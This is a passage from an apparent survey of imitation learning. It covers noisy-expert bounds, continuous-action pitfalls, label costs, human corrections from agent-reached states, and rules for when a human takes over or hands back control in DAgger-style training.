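The theorem for full demonstrations also assumes that the expert is the one the agent ought to match. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert who means to follow a good policy π* but slips with probability η at each step. The agent observes

π_η = (1 − η)π* + ην

where ν gives the probability of each possible slip. The aim is to match the clean policy π*, slips excluded.

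Even if the developer knows η and ν, getting within a distance ε of the clean expert can take a number of full demonstrations on the order of

(1 − η)^−(T+2) · ln(|Π|/δ) / ε

The distance here compares the runs that the agent and the clean expert would produce. Sriraman and colleagues prove that no method using recorded demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in T in the worst case. With interaction, their algorithm NAIL needs a number of rounds on the order of

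T² · ln|Π| / (ε²(1 − η)²)

For T = 100 and η = 0.2, the factor in front of the logarithm is about 8 billion for full demonstrations and about 16,000 with interaction, though the interactive bound also rises faster as ε shrinks. If the clean expert always takes the same action in the same state and the slips are scattered enough, a variant of NAIL has a bound that doesn't depend on T, and it can be run without knowing η or ν.

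The difference arises because an expert who makes a mistake at one step in five completes a 100-step demonstration without a mistake about once in five billion attempts. The later parts of the demonstrations therefore come from states that an expert who made no mistakes might never visit. An agent that has learned the early steps can reach step 80 without a mistake and ask the expert what to do there, and the expert will be right four times out of five.

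The problem nearly disappears for more careful experts. With η = 0.01, the offline factor is about 3, so slips start to matter when the expert makes more than about one per demonstration. The worst case also involves slips that spoil the rest of the run, but people often notice a wrong keystroke and fix it, which turns the slip into a useful example of recovery.

Language models played both expert and learner in the experiments. In one experiment, a small model learned to add 31 numbers and report the remainder after division by 7, writing out the intermediate results. The expert corrupted each symbol with probability 0.2 until it made its first error, then corrupted every symbol after that. NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while behaviour cloning had learned nothing after more than a million interactions with the expert. Standard on-policy distillation, in which the expert scores text written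 by the learner, also failed. In that method the learner samples its words at random, whereas NAIL's learner always writes the most probable word. Visiting the learner's own states was therefore not enough, because its random errors could lead to states where the expert's advice was of little use.

The other experiment used school mathematics problems. The expert model normally solved 60% of them, but the researchers made it so random that it solved none. One version of NAIL still learned something from this expert, while the baselines stayed at zero. With the normal expert, all the interactive methods beat behaviour cloning. However, the learner was about a quarter of the expert's size, so part of that gap may be because it couldn't fully represent the expert's policy.

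### Steering angles

Counting disagreements makes sense when actions come from a list. But a steering angle can take any value, and an agent that is always off by a hundredth of a degree disagrees with the expert at every step, so p is 1 and the guarantee puts no useful limit on how badly the agent performs.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that imitation can fail badly even in systems that settle down after a push, where it should be easy. For some of these systems, if a method learns only from demonstrations and produces a smooth policy without elaborate randomness, the policy's error in use exceeds the best achievable error on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, T. If each step magnified an error by 10%, a deviation of a hundredth of a millimetre would become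 14 centimetres after 100 steps.

The proof considers two possible systems, each with its own expert, that the agent has too little data to tell apart. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. The corrections that stabilise one system destabilise the other, so whatever the agent learns will make small errors grow in at least one of them.

In a simulation of such a system, ordinary behaviour cloning drifted badly. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, did better, especially when the agent committed to four or eight actions at a time (action chunking). Sending the system random inputs, or none at all, caused larger errors at first, but these didn't build up, and by the end they were smaller than those of every learned policy.

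The exponential growth doesn't occur in all continuous control. The walking figure in the experiments in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* also had continuous actions, and it did as well over 500 steps as over 50. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out over the possible states. Varied demonstrations can therefore partly replace demonstrations that start from states the agent reached. But in some cases where the system is unstable to begin with, no method that relies only on the expert's recordings avoids exponential growth, whatever kind of policy it uses.

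### What a label costs

The claim that interaction has no general advantage depends on counting whole runs. DAgger asks the expert to label all 100 states of a 100-step run, even if the agent already knows what to do in 95 of them. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead. Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the agent, picks one state from the run at random, asks the expert about it and updates the policy at once. After M labels, the agent falls short of the expert by at most

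u·T · (ln|Π| + 2 ln(1/δ)) / M

If one such label costs as much as k steps of an ordinary demonstration, the money for M labels would buy kM/T full demonstrations. The bound for that many demonstrations is on the order of R·T·ln|Π|/(kM), so labels have the better guarantee when k is well below R/u.

For a 100-turn task scored by wasted turns, R is 100. If the worst mistake wastes two turns, labels are better as long as each takes much less effort than demonstrating 50 turns. Many tasks are pass or fail, with R = 1. If the worst mistake lowers the expert's chance of finishing the task from 95% to 85%, u is 0.1 and the threshold is 10. If the agent can delete the only copy of a database, u and the threshold are both close to 1, and labels lose their advantage because k is at least 1. Since u measures the worst possible mistake, the guarantee fails if even one possible mistake is irreversible.

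Li and Zhang also describe a task in which mixing demonstrations and queries beats using either alone. The expert walks along a cliff edge, where any wrong move is fatal, and occasionally strays onto a safe slope. A wrong move on the slope leads to a rest area, and an agent that doesn't know the way out stays there. The expert never visits the rest area, so behaviour cloning can't learn the way out and has to learn the right move for nearly every spot on the slope. An agent that learns only from queries keeps falling off the cliff before it has seen much of the edge. An agent matches the expert if it has enough demonstrations to cover the edge and a few queries to learn the way out of the rest area.

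On four simulated movement tasks with trained networks as experts, Li and Zhang found that STAGGER often matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many labelled states. When they weighted a label as two demonstrated steps, starting with some full demonstrations and then switching to label queries worked better than either method alone, given a suitable split. Li and Zhang chose this weighting. With a human expert, k, the weight of a label relative to a demonstrated step, also has to include the time spent reading what the agent has already done.

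### Which start the theory favours

Several of these conditions can hold in the same project, and they may point in different directions.

| Condition | Start favoured | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can represent the policy of a reliable expert, actions come from a list, and a labelled run costs as much as a demonstration | Ordinary | The loss needn't grow with T beyond the size of the reward, and interaction can't improve on this in general (*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*) |
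| The agent can't represent the policy, but the expert visits all the states it reaches | Ordinary, ideally reweighted with a simulator | The cost is at most T·C·u·e (Spencer and colleagues) |
| The agent can't represent the policy and reaches states the expert never visits | Agent-reached | Full demonstrations leave the T²e penalty in place (Spencer and colleagues) |
| The agent can represent only the expert's value function | Agent-reached, with a method such as OVI | Full demonstrations may have to cover every state (Viano and colleagues) |
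| The expert slips more than about once per demonstration | Agent-reached | Exponential against polynomial growth in T (Sriraman and colleagues) |
| Actions are continuous and the expert keeps the system stable | Ordinary, if the demonstrations are varied | Spread-out data limits the growth of errors (Simchowitz and colleagues) |
| Actions are continuous and the system is unstable | Agent-reached, by elimination | Recorded demonstrations alone can fail whatever the method (Simchowitz and colleagues) |
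| Mistakes are cheap to repair and single labels are affordable | Agent-reached | Labels give the better guarantee when k is well below R/u (Li and Zhang) |
| Some mistakes are fatal and others leave the agent stuck | Ordinary first, then agent-reached | Demonstrations keep the agent alive long enough to ask useful questions (Li and Zhang) |
| The expert relied on information missing from the recording | Neither is enough by itself | The data may fit both the best and the worst policy (Tennenholtz and colleagues) |

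## Can people give good corrections in states the agent reached?

Most guarantees for DAgger assume that the expert can name the right action in any state the agent reaches. A computer program that has solved the task can do this. A person may find it harder, because the states are unfamiliar and someone who only relabels the agent's states never sees what their advice would have done. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) tested relabelling against full demonstrations, using computed experts in some experiments and people in another.

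### When the expert is a program

The computed experts worked in 100 random grid worlds of 15 × 15 squares, each with one goal square worth 10 points and a 10-point penalty on about 8% of squares. At every step, the agent had a 16% chance of landing on a different neighbouring square from the one it chose. With a linear model, DAgger beat full demonstrations, though neither matched the expert. With decision trees 100 levels deep, which could represent the expert's policy, both methods matched the expert after about the same amount of data. Both still matched it, though more slowly, when the expert gave a random label 30% of the time.

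The theory predicts both results, though the random slips probably helped the full demonstrations. The slips pushed the expert off its intended path, so it showed how to get back, which the driver in the kart experiment did not do.

In another simulation, relabelling did worse than full demonstrations even though every label was correct. A robot, modelled as a point, starts at (−15, −10) and has 35 steps to reach (0, 0). Where both coordinates exceed 12, its mass rises from 1 to 4, so the same push changes its speed a quarter as much. The expert uses one linear control rule in the light region and another in the heavy region, but the agent can learn only one rule for both. The expert's demonstrations stay in the light region, so an agent that copied them needed only the light rule and matched the expert. DAgger's policies strayed into the heavy region and collected labels there. The agent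 then had to fit one rule to both regions and never matched the expert.

### The wrong branch

Laskey and colleagues also proved that DAgger can settle permanently on a bad policy, even with unlimited data and correct labels. Their example is a three-step task in which the agent goes left or right at each step and can learn only two policies, "always left" and "always right".

The expert goes left at the first step. This leads to the good branch three times out of four; otherwise the agent ends up in the bad branch by chance. Going right at the first step always leads to the bad branch. At both remaining steps, the correct action is left in the good branch and right in the bad branch.

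A full demonstration therefore gives the labels left, left, left with probability 3/4, and left, right, right with probability 1/4. The agent adopts whichever label is more common in its data. "Always left" is the better policy because it disagrees with the expert 0.5 times per run on average, while "always right" disagrees once. Each full demonstration adds an average of 2.5 lefts and 0.5 rights, so with enough of them the agent is certain to choose "always left".

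Now suppose DAgger begins with a single "seed" demonstration that happens to take the bad branch. This demonstration contains one left and two rights, so the agent learns "always right". The agent's next run goes straight to the bad branch, where the expert again gives the correct labels: left, right, right. Every later run adds the same three labels. The expert marks the first step as wrong each time, but rights still outnumber lefts two to one in the data, so the agent keeps learning "always right".

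"Right" wins the vote only if more than three-quarters of the seed demonstrations take the bad branch. With one to four seeds, all of them must take it.

| Seed demonstrations | Number that must take the bad branch | Chance of lock-in straight after seeding | Chance of lock-in at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 25.3% |
| 2 | 2 | 1/16 | 6.9% |
| 3 | 3 | 1/64 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 4 | 1/256 | 1.6% |
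| 5 | 4 | 1/64 | 1.6% |

The last column assumes that each round of DAgger adds one run and that the agent goes left if the vote is tied. It is higher than the column before it because an agent that has learned "always left" still lands on the bad branch a quarter of the time, and a few such runs can change the result of the vote. This also explains the odd figure for five seeds. The fifth run carries the same risk whether the expert or the agent produces it, so an extra demonstration never raises the overall risk.

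A developer can therefore make lock-in very unlikely by giving enough full demonstrations before the agent starts to produce its own states. With 20 of these, the chance of lock-in is about one in 800,000. A developer can also keep adding full demonstrations later, as Cheng and Boots recommend for a different kind of instability. In this task, adding more than one demonstration for every two of the agent's runs would eventually turn the vote back to left. The example depends on a very limited agent. An agent that could go left at the first step and right on the bad branch would learn the expert's policy from the same labels.

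### Ten people and a pile of blocks

For the experiment with people, Laskey and colleagues used a robot arm that could rotate at its base and extend. The arm had to separate one of four blocks from the others, so that the block's centre was at least 10 cm from theirs. A neural network chose the arm's movements based on an overhead camera image.

Ten students at Berkeley, who knew robotics but not the algorithms, each trained two policies. Each student first gave 20 full demonstrations with a game controller, which were used to train both policies. For one policy, the student then gave 40 more full demonstrations. For the other, the student relabelled 40 of the robot's own runs, in two rounds of 20. The student watched each run on video at half speed and used a mouse to show how the arm should have moved, while an overlay displayed the size of the requested movement.

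The policies trained on 60 full demonstrations succeeded in about 60% of tests, compared with about 40% for those trained partly on relabelled runs.

Laskey and colleagues looked for two causes, one of which was that the robot's runs contained harder states. The early policies reached states where the arm would have to back up or change direction quickly, which the students' own demonstrations rarely required. On held-out data of the kind each policy had trained on, policies trained on relabelled data made larger errors than those trained on the students' demonstrations, averaging 3.4 mm against 2.1 mm in extension and 0.014 against 0.009 radians in rotation. However, these gaps are only about 1.3 and 1.6 times their standard errors if we treat the groups as independent. Inconsistent labels would also raise the error, so this test can't show that the states were harder.

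The other possible cause was the labelling. Five of the students gave five more demonstrations each with the controller, then tried to reproduce their own movements with the labelling tool. The correlation between the two sets of controls was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extension. Squaring these figures shows that the labels accounted for about 36% of the variation in how the students had rotated the arm and about 5% in how they had extended it.

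### The starting state or the form of help?

Relabelling changed two things at once. The students dealt with states that the robot had reached, and they watched a video instead of controlling the arm. Either change could have made the results worse, so the 60% and 40% aren't enough to conclude that people teach badly from states the agent reached. A third condition, in which students took over the arm in those same states and drove it from there, would have separated the two effects.

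The labels in the matching test were poor even though its states were familiar, having come from the students' own demonstrations. This suggests that the form of help was the problem. However, nobody drove the same stretch twice with the controller, so some of the mismatch may be ordinary variation in how a person moves. The test also doesn't show how much the poor labels lowered the success rate.

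Later experiments kept the controls the same and changed where people started. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, had people steer a simulated robot arm by moving a smartphone. Each operator gave 30 full demonstrations, then supplied the same amount of additional data either as more full demonstrations or as takeovers from the agent's runs. When training used only the human actions, the results were close:

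- On a coffee-machine task with three operators, takeovers gave 69.6% success and full demonstrations 64.9%, with a spread of 8 to 10 points around each average.
- On a task that involved threading a rod through a ring, with one operator, takeovers gave 75.3% and full demonstrations 76.7%.

Takeovers did better, reaching about 87% on both tasks, when the agent also trained on its own actions from those runs and human actions made up half of each training batch. Starting from states the agent had reached therefore did no harm here, but most of the benefit depended on how the training used the data.

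Zurbrügg, Portela and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *VR-DAgger*, using a simulated robot hand that copied the operator's hand movements in virtual reality. Every policy trained on 150 demonstrations. Either all 150 began at the ordinary start, or 50 did and in the other 100 the operator took over partway through a failed run and continued to the end. The operator chose where to take over by watching the whole failed run or by picking from three two-second clips of moments when the policy was most uncertain. The hard tests varied the starting positions more than the training had.

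| Test | Full demonstrations only | Takeovers after watching whole runs | Takeovers chosen from clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a pan on a burner | 50% | 67% | 72% |
| Pan, hard | 30% | 34% | 36% |
| Open a drawer | 93% | 97% | 97% |
| Drawer, hard | 79% | 92% | 86% |
| Turn a valve | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Valve, hard | 84% | 98% | 92% |

Takeovers matched or beat full demonstrations in almost every case. When people watched whole runs, each takeover took 17 to 21 seconds including watching time, about twice as long as a full demonstration. With clips, it took 10 to 13 seconds, only about one or two seconds longer than a full demonstration.

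The effect was larger in *EgoRecovery* (2026), which started its robot tests after the task had already gone wrong. A policy trained on 50 ordinary robot demonstrations never recovered, and adding 300 recordings of people doing the task successfully didn't help. Adding 50 robot demonstrations that began in failed situations raised the recovery rate to 52.5%.

Given these experiments, relabelling probably caused more of the trouble in 2016 than the starting states did. People seem able to give useful demonstrations from states the agent reached if they can act and see what happens.

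### Labelling a drone's flight

People can also relabel well enough when the action is simple and the interface helps them. In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) used DAgger to teach a small drone to fly through a forest. The drone moved forward at a fixed speed, and a linear model set its sideways speed from the camera image. A human pilot supplied the labels with a joystick while the drone flew itself.

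The pilot's labels went wrong in two ways. The pilot could easily choose left or right, but couldn't judge how sharply to turn without seeing the drone respond, and often asked for too sharp a turn. To help, Ross and colleagues drew a line on the video that moved with the joystick and showed roughly where the drone would go. The pilot also reacted late when the drone suddenly headed for a tree, so they let the pilot label the flight afterwards, with the video playing at a third of its normal speed.

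For safety, the pilot could take over or make an emergency landing before a crash, so some of the worst states were missing from the data. DAgger's guarantee still holds if the drone can learn a policy that would keep it out of those states.

In an indoor test with artificial trees, the pilot no longer had to intervene after three rounds. In a park with about one tree per 12 × 12 metres, the final policy flew an average of about 50 metres between failures, while the pilot had covered more than 220 metres without hitting a tree. In a dense forest, the drone averaged about 40 metres and the pilot about 80. Many of the drone's failures happened because its camera had a narrow view and couldn't pick out thin branches, which had little to do with the labels. The study didn't train a comparison policy on the same amount of ordinary flying, so it shows that human labels were usable but not that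 they were better than more demonstrations.

Both studies slowed the video and showed people the size of their command, so these aids don't explain why the drone did well and the arm did badly. Each label took one number for the drone and two for the arm, and more complicated robots need many more. Mandlekar and colleagues note that a 30-second task with 20 actions per second requires 600 labels, each specifying a movement and rotation in three dimensions. *RoboCopilot* (2025) notes that a person can relabel driving or flying with a wheel or joystick, but that there is no obvious way to do it for a robot that handles objects. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023) says relabeling is hard because people rely on timely feedback to control their movements.

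Software work may be easier to relabel. In the refund example, the developer can reread the code before writing "undo that edit" and doesn't have to judge the size of a movement. But they still have to predict what an untried action would reveal, such as the output of a test the agent never ran.

### Getting more from imprecise corrections

One way to handle poor labels is to treat them as approximate. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) builds on a method that treats a correction as the centre of a range of acceptable actions. The range is wider when the correction is further from what the robot did. Suppose the robot moves 1 cm to the left and the person corrects this to 3 cm. If the range extends half that difference on either side of the correction, any movement from 2 to 4 cm to the left counts as acceptable. The person then needs to get the direction right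 but the size only roughly right, which suits the kind of mistake the drone pilot made.

Their own addition, SeRA, also gets labels for states where the person gave none:

1. The robot works while a person corrects it from time to time, and the developer retrains the policy after each round.
2. Later versions of the policy choose actions for the states in earlier runs.
3. If enough of these versions agree, the newest one's choice becomes the label.
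4. The label gets a wider acceptable range than a human correction would, because all the versions may share the same mistake.

On a real tomato-picking task, this raised the success rate from 40% to 80% with the same human corrections and the same amount of training, so the improvement came from using the corrections better.

A person can also describe the mistake in words. The system in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* uses a spoken correction to relabel the actions that led up to a takeover, so the person doesn't have to work out the exact movements.

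### What has changed since 2016

Laskey and colleagues suggested that more expressive models would reduce the advantage of training on states the agent reached. Models have become much more expressive since then. Zurbrügg and colleagues used diffusion policies, which can represent several good ways to act in the same state, as did Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *BlenDAgger*. Takeovers still helped in the virtual-reality experiment, especially on the hard tests.

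Relabelling is also less suitable for these newer policies because they plan about 16 actions at a time and need consecutive expert actions to copy. A takeover supplies these, but relabelled actions joined together don't form a movement the expert would have made.

Controls have also improved. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) compared a keyboard, a virtual-reality controller and a linked pair of arms, in which the robot follows an arm that the operator moves. The linked arms were fastest on both real-world tasks, and their advantage was larger on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which requires precise placement, than on sorting cubes.

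The robot can also help with the correction. In BlenDAgger, the robot carries out a weighted average of the person's command and its own planned action. The person's command gets more weight when they push harder, when it differs from the planned action, or when the policy is in an unfamiliar state. With two of the researchers giving the corrections, the final policies succeeded 70% of the time at putting a can in a cupboard and 50% at scooping almonds, compared with 40% and 15% for ordinary takeovers.

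Smith and colleagues then tested both methods with 14 people who had little experience with robots. Blending let them finish sooner and spend less time correcting. A standard questionnaire gave inconclusive results on whether it changed their workload. Their corrections improved the policies less than the researchers' had. On the almond task, training on the novices' ordinary takeovers lowered the policy's success rate to 0%. Inexperience may not be the only reason, because the researchers used a virtual-reality controller for these tasks and the novices used a different device.

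People can therefore give poor corrections even when they control the robot directly. In *Q-OIL* (2026), Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues also found that people's actions are often suboptimal when they take over. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people corrected a moving robot by placing points for it to travel through. Experts guided it away from places where it would fail, while less experienced people often put the points in the wrong place and sent it on detours.

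The quality of corrections also depends on how good the agent already is. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to watch a robot arm place coloured shapes in matching holes and to push the arm when it needed correcting. The robot would have succeeded by itself in 25% of trials for half of the participants and in 75% for the other half. People failed to correct 11% of the weak robot's mistakes, compared with 3% of the better robot's. They also made unnecessary corrections to 2% of the weak robot's correct attempts and 10% of the better robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people gave the weak robot the benefit of the doubt and held the better one to a higher standard. They had expected people to trust the better robot more and correct it less. If the same thing happens as a single agent improves,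 its early training data will lack some corrections it needed, and its later data will include more unnecessary ones.

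## Who decides when a person takes over and hands back control?

The people who corrected Wang and colleagues' shape-sorting robot decided for themselves when to push its arm, and sometimes picked bad moments. Developers can instead pick the moments at random or have software pick them. They can also let the person and the machine share control at the same time, so that no one has to decide when to switch.

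### Blending two commands

In shared autonomy, a person and a machine control one system together to reach the person's goal. This helps someone who steers a robot arm with a joystick, for instance, because the joystick moves in fewer directions than the arm. One way to combine their commands, as BlenDAgger does, is to average them at every moment:

executed action = (1 − α) × person's command + α × machine's command

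In *A Policy-Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) let the machine's share of control, α, vary between 0 and 1 depending on how confident the software is about the person's goal. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) tested a version in which confidence is 1 − d/D when the distance d to the nearest target is less than D, and zero otherwise. If D is 40 cm and the hand is 30 cm from a cup, confidence is 0.25. If α is also 0.25, a person who commands 4 cm left while the software plans 4 cm forward gets 3 cm left and 1 cm forward.

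The software has to infer the goal before the person has finished steering towards it. Javdani and colleagues give it a list of possible goals and a model of how people steer towards each one, in which efficient commands are more likely than wasteful ones. Bayes' rule then gives

P(goal | commands so far) ∝ P(goal) × P(first command | goal) × P(second command | goal) × …

Suppose a canteen, a block and a cup are equally likely goals, and someone who wants the cup is four times as likely to push left as someone who wants either of the others. After one push to the left, the probability that the person wants the cup is 4/6, or 67%. After two, it is 16/18, or 89%. The software has to calculate this from the person's commands, not the arm's path. It helps steer the arm, so if it counted the arm's approach to the cup as evidence, its own assistance would raise the cup's probability.

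Confidence may also come too late, because software may be unable to identify the goal until the person has nearly reached it. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) point this out in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*. They instead have the software choose the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals, weighted by probability. If all three objects are in front of the hand, the arm can move forward before the software knows which one the person wants. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) avoided needing a list of goals by training the software on rewards, with the person's command as one of its inputs.

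In the 2015 study, ten people with robotics experience picked up objects using both blending and the expected-cost method. They were faster and used the joysticks less with the expected-cost method. They felt more in control with blending and tended to prefer it, though the preference was not statistically significant.

### Whose action should the agent copy?

Blending can help a person finish a task, but it produces awkward training data because the agent could copy any of three actions at every moment: the person's command, its own planned action, or the mixture the robot carried out.

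People adjust their commands to the help they get, so those commands can be poor examples for an agent to copy. One participant in the 2015 study never pushed the joystick along one axis, because the software always moved the arm along that axis towards the objects. An agent that copied this person's commands would never make that movement. Other participants often pushed against the assistance, so copying their commands would partly teach an agent to cancel out the software.

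Copying the executed action has a different drawback, because part of that action came from the agent. If the agent plans to move 1 cm, the person asks for 3 cm, and α is 0.5, the arm moves 2 cm. The agent then learns only half of the correction.

The states are just as hard to classify, because the person and the agent reach each one together when their control is blended. If the person's input halves each of the agent's errors, the data won't include the states that the full errors would have led to.

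Switching control between the person and the agent avoids the labelling problem because only one of them acts at a time. But it requires a gating rule that determines when the person takes over and when the agent resumes.

### Coin tosses and human judgement

Under DAgger's random mixing, chance decides when the expert takes over and hands back control, regardless of the state. If the expert acts at each step with probability β, an unbroken stretch of expert control lasts 1/(1 − β) steps on average. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) ran DAgger on a driving task, starting with β at 0.85 and multiplying it by 0.85 after each round. The average stretch therefore fell from 6.7 steps in the first round to 1.8 in the fifth.

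A computer program can supply good labels while sharing control with the agent, but when a human driver turns the wheel, often nothing happens. Kelly and colleagues argue that drivers experience this as a lag in the controls and change how they steer. Pilots sometimes react similarly, overcorrecting when an aircraft's control system modifies their inputs. In the simulated driving task, DAgger's learning became unstable in the later rounds, when the agent had more control. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the human labels had got worse, though they didn't measure this.

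Human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger) lets the person decide both when to take over and when to hand back control. The agent drives until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe state. The person then takes over by turning the wheel, steers back to safety and presses a button to return control. Only the person's driving goes into the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger by having human drivers teach a car to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. HG-DAgger, DAgger and behaviour cloning each started with 10,000 labelled steps and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two. On a real car with simulated obstacles, it had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and one road departure, and behaviour cloning had one collision and six departures. Kelly and colleagues caution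 that the road test was too small to be statistically convincing.

HG-DAgger is unsuitable where people can't spot danger and react quickly, and its data contain only the mistakes somebody noticed. The person also has to guess whether the agent can cope once it has control again. Hu and colleagues' operators avoid this guess by never handing control back.

### Calling the expert automatically

Software can monitor the agent instead and call the expert when necessary. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which trains a classifier to predict, without asking the expert, whether the agent's steering angle will differ from the expert's by more than a threshold. The expert drives when the classifier predicts a larger difference, and control returns to the agent as soon as the prediction changes. On a steering scale from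 −1 to 1, Zhang and Cho set the threshold at 0.05, which marked a little over a fifth of the initial training examples as unsafe.

Zhang and Cho's expert was a rule-based controller in a racing simulator. SafeDAgger and ordinary DAgger added the same number of labelled images in each round, but DAgger's were a random sample of the states it had visited. SafeDAgger improved faster, and after three rounds its agent drove the test tracks perfectly. Choosing states by predicted disagreement therefore worked better than choosing them at random, at least with an expert that could take over for a thirtieth of a second, which a person couldn't do. Zhang and Cho also trained the classifier to predict disagreement one second ahead, which would give a human driver some warning, and got similar results.

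*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) trains several networks to do the same job and lets the agent act only if their average action is close to the expert's and their actions vary little. The second condition is needed because a disagreement of a given size is more dangerous in some states than in others, such as beside a wall rather than on an open road. High variation suggests an unfamiliar state, and unfamiliar states are more likely to be dangerous because experts tend to stay away from danger. The expert takes over when either condition fails and hands back control when both hold again. Since the first condition uses the expert's actual action, a person would have to keep supplying actions even while the agent was in control. This was no burden in the paper's pendulum experiment, where the expert was a mathematical control rule.

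With a single threshold, control can pass back and forth whenever the score hovers around it. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, use two thresholds, much as a thermostat might turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 21. The expert takes over when a classifier predicts a large disagreement. They keep control until the actual difference between their action and the agent's falls below a smaller value. Hoque and colleagues measure the load on the person as

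burden = L × C + D

where C is the number of switches in either direction, D is the number of actions the person takes, and L is the time that one switch costs, measured in actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each involve 20 switches and cost 20L + 20. Two takeovers of ten actions each cost 4L + 20. If L is 5, the totals are 120 and 40.

In a test of both rules, a human supervisor helped a robot smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric. The robot didn't retrain, so the test measured the value of the help itself, not of the data it produced. In ten trials each, SafeDAgger's rule led to 53 switches of control, 34 human actions and two successes, while LazyDAgger's led to 21 switches, 43 human actions and eight successes. SafeDAgger's takeovers often ended before the robot had got through the difficult part. In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the software never switched control to the human.

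A familiar state can also be difficult, such as when a robot has to lower a ring over a peg. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) calls the person when a state is novel or risky. It measures novelty by how much the outputs of several networks vary, and risk as one minus the estimated chance that the agent will finish the task from that state. The developer sets a budget, such as 1%, and the software sets each threshold so that about 1% of the states visited so far would exceed it. The person keeps control until the agent's action is close to theirs and the risk is below its median, a much stricter test than the one for takeover.

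In a simulated version of the ring task with a human operator, ThriftyDAgger's agent succeeded in 73 of 100 tests. HG-DAgger's succeeded in 57, LazyDAgger's in 48 and SafeDAgger's in 24. Hoque and colleagues conclude that their rule picks moments as informative as those a knowledgeable person would choose. But ThriftyDAgger's takeovers were so long that the operator supplied about 4,150 actions during training, compared with about 1,700 for HG-DAgger. The extra data could explain the better result. On a block-stacking task, ThriftyDAgger again used more human actions than HG-DAgger but succeeded less often, 52 times to 56.

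### Watching, waiting and interruptions

The rules produce demonstrations from different starting states and make different demands on the person.

| Gating rule | Where takeovers start | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Random mixing | Any state, whether or not anything is wrong | Supply an action at every step without knowing which ones will take effect |
| HG-DAgger | States that look unsafe to the person | Watch constantly and judge when to take over and hand back |
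| SafeDAgger | States where the software predicts disagreement | Respond to frequent calls, many of them very short |
| EnsembleDAgger | Novel states, and states where the agent and expert disagree | Supply an action at every step so that the software can compare |
| LazyDAgger | States where the software predicts disagreement | Respond to fewer, longer calls, and trust the software to make them |
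| ThriftyDAgger | Novel states, and familiar ones where the agent is likely to fail | Respond to a limited number of long calls, and trust the software to make them |

To compare these demands, Hoque and colleagues put ten people in charge of three simulated robots doing the ring task. Under the machine-gated rules, participants played a card-matching game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. Under HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and had no game. The figures are averages per participant.

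| Gating rule | Takeovers | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | no game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Participants found HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger more mentally demanding and more frustrating than the other two. They struggled to keep track of three robots at once, and they felt that SafeDAgger kept sending requests for help in nearly identical situations. HG-DAgger would probably have compared better if participants had watched only one robot. The study counted completed tasks, so it doesn't show which rule produced the best training data.

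Automatic calls free people from watching only if the software rarely misses a failure. Developers can use human takeovers to set the threshold for a call. Kelly and colleagues recorded how much the outputs of an ensemble of networks varied each time a driver took over, and set the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these values. In simulation, agents that started in states above this threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as agents that started below it. A developer could therefore begin with a person watching and use that person's takeovers to set up the automatic calls.

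### Handing control back on time

Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, built a machine-gated system for two-armed robots with separate tests for takeover and handback. It works as follows:

1. The system stores the camera images and actions from all the agent's training data.
2. While the agent is in control, the system compares the current images and the agent's next 40 planned actions with the stored ones, five times a second. It searches only parts of the recordings from about the same stage of the task, because similar images can require different actions at other stages.
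3. If the images or the actions match too poorly on two checks in a row, the operator takes over. The operator's control arms have been moving along with the robot, so the correction can begin at once.
4. The agent keeps planning in the background while the operator works. The system now compares these plans with all the stored data, because the operator may have moved the task forward. Two good matches in a row return control to the agent.
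5. The developer retrains the agent on the operator's segments from successful attempts, mixed with the earlier data.

Tang and Zhi set the thresholds using six successful demonstrations that they kept out of training. A score counts towards a takeover if it falls among the worst 5% of scores from these demonstrations. For a handback, the scores have to be better than the worst 30%.

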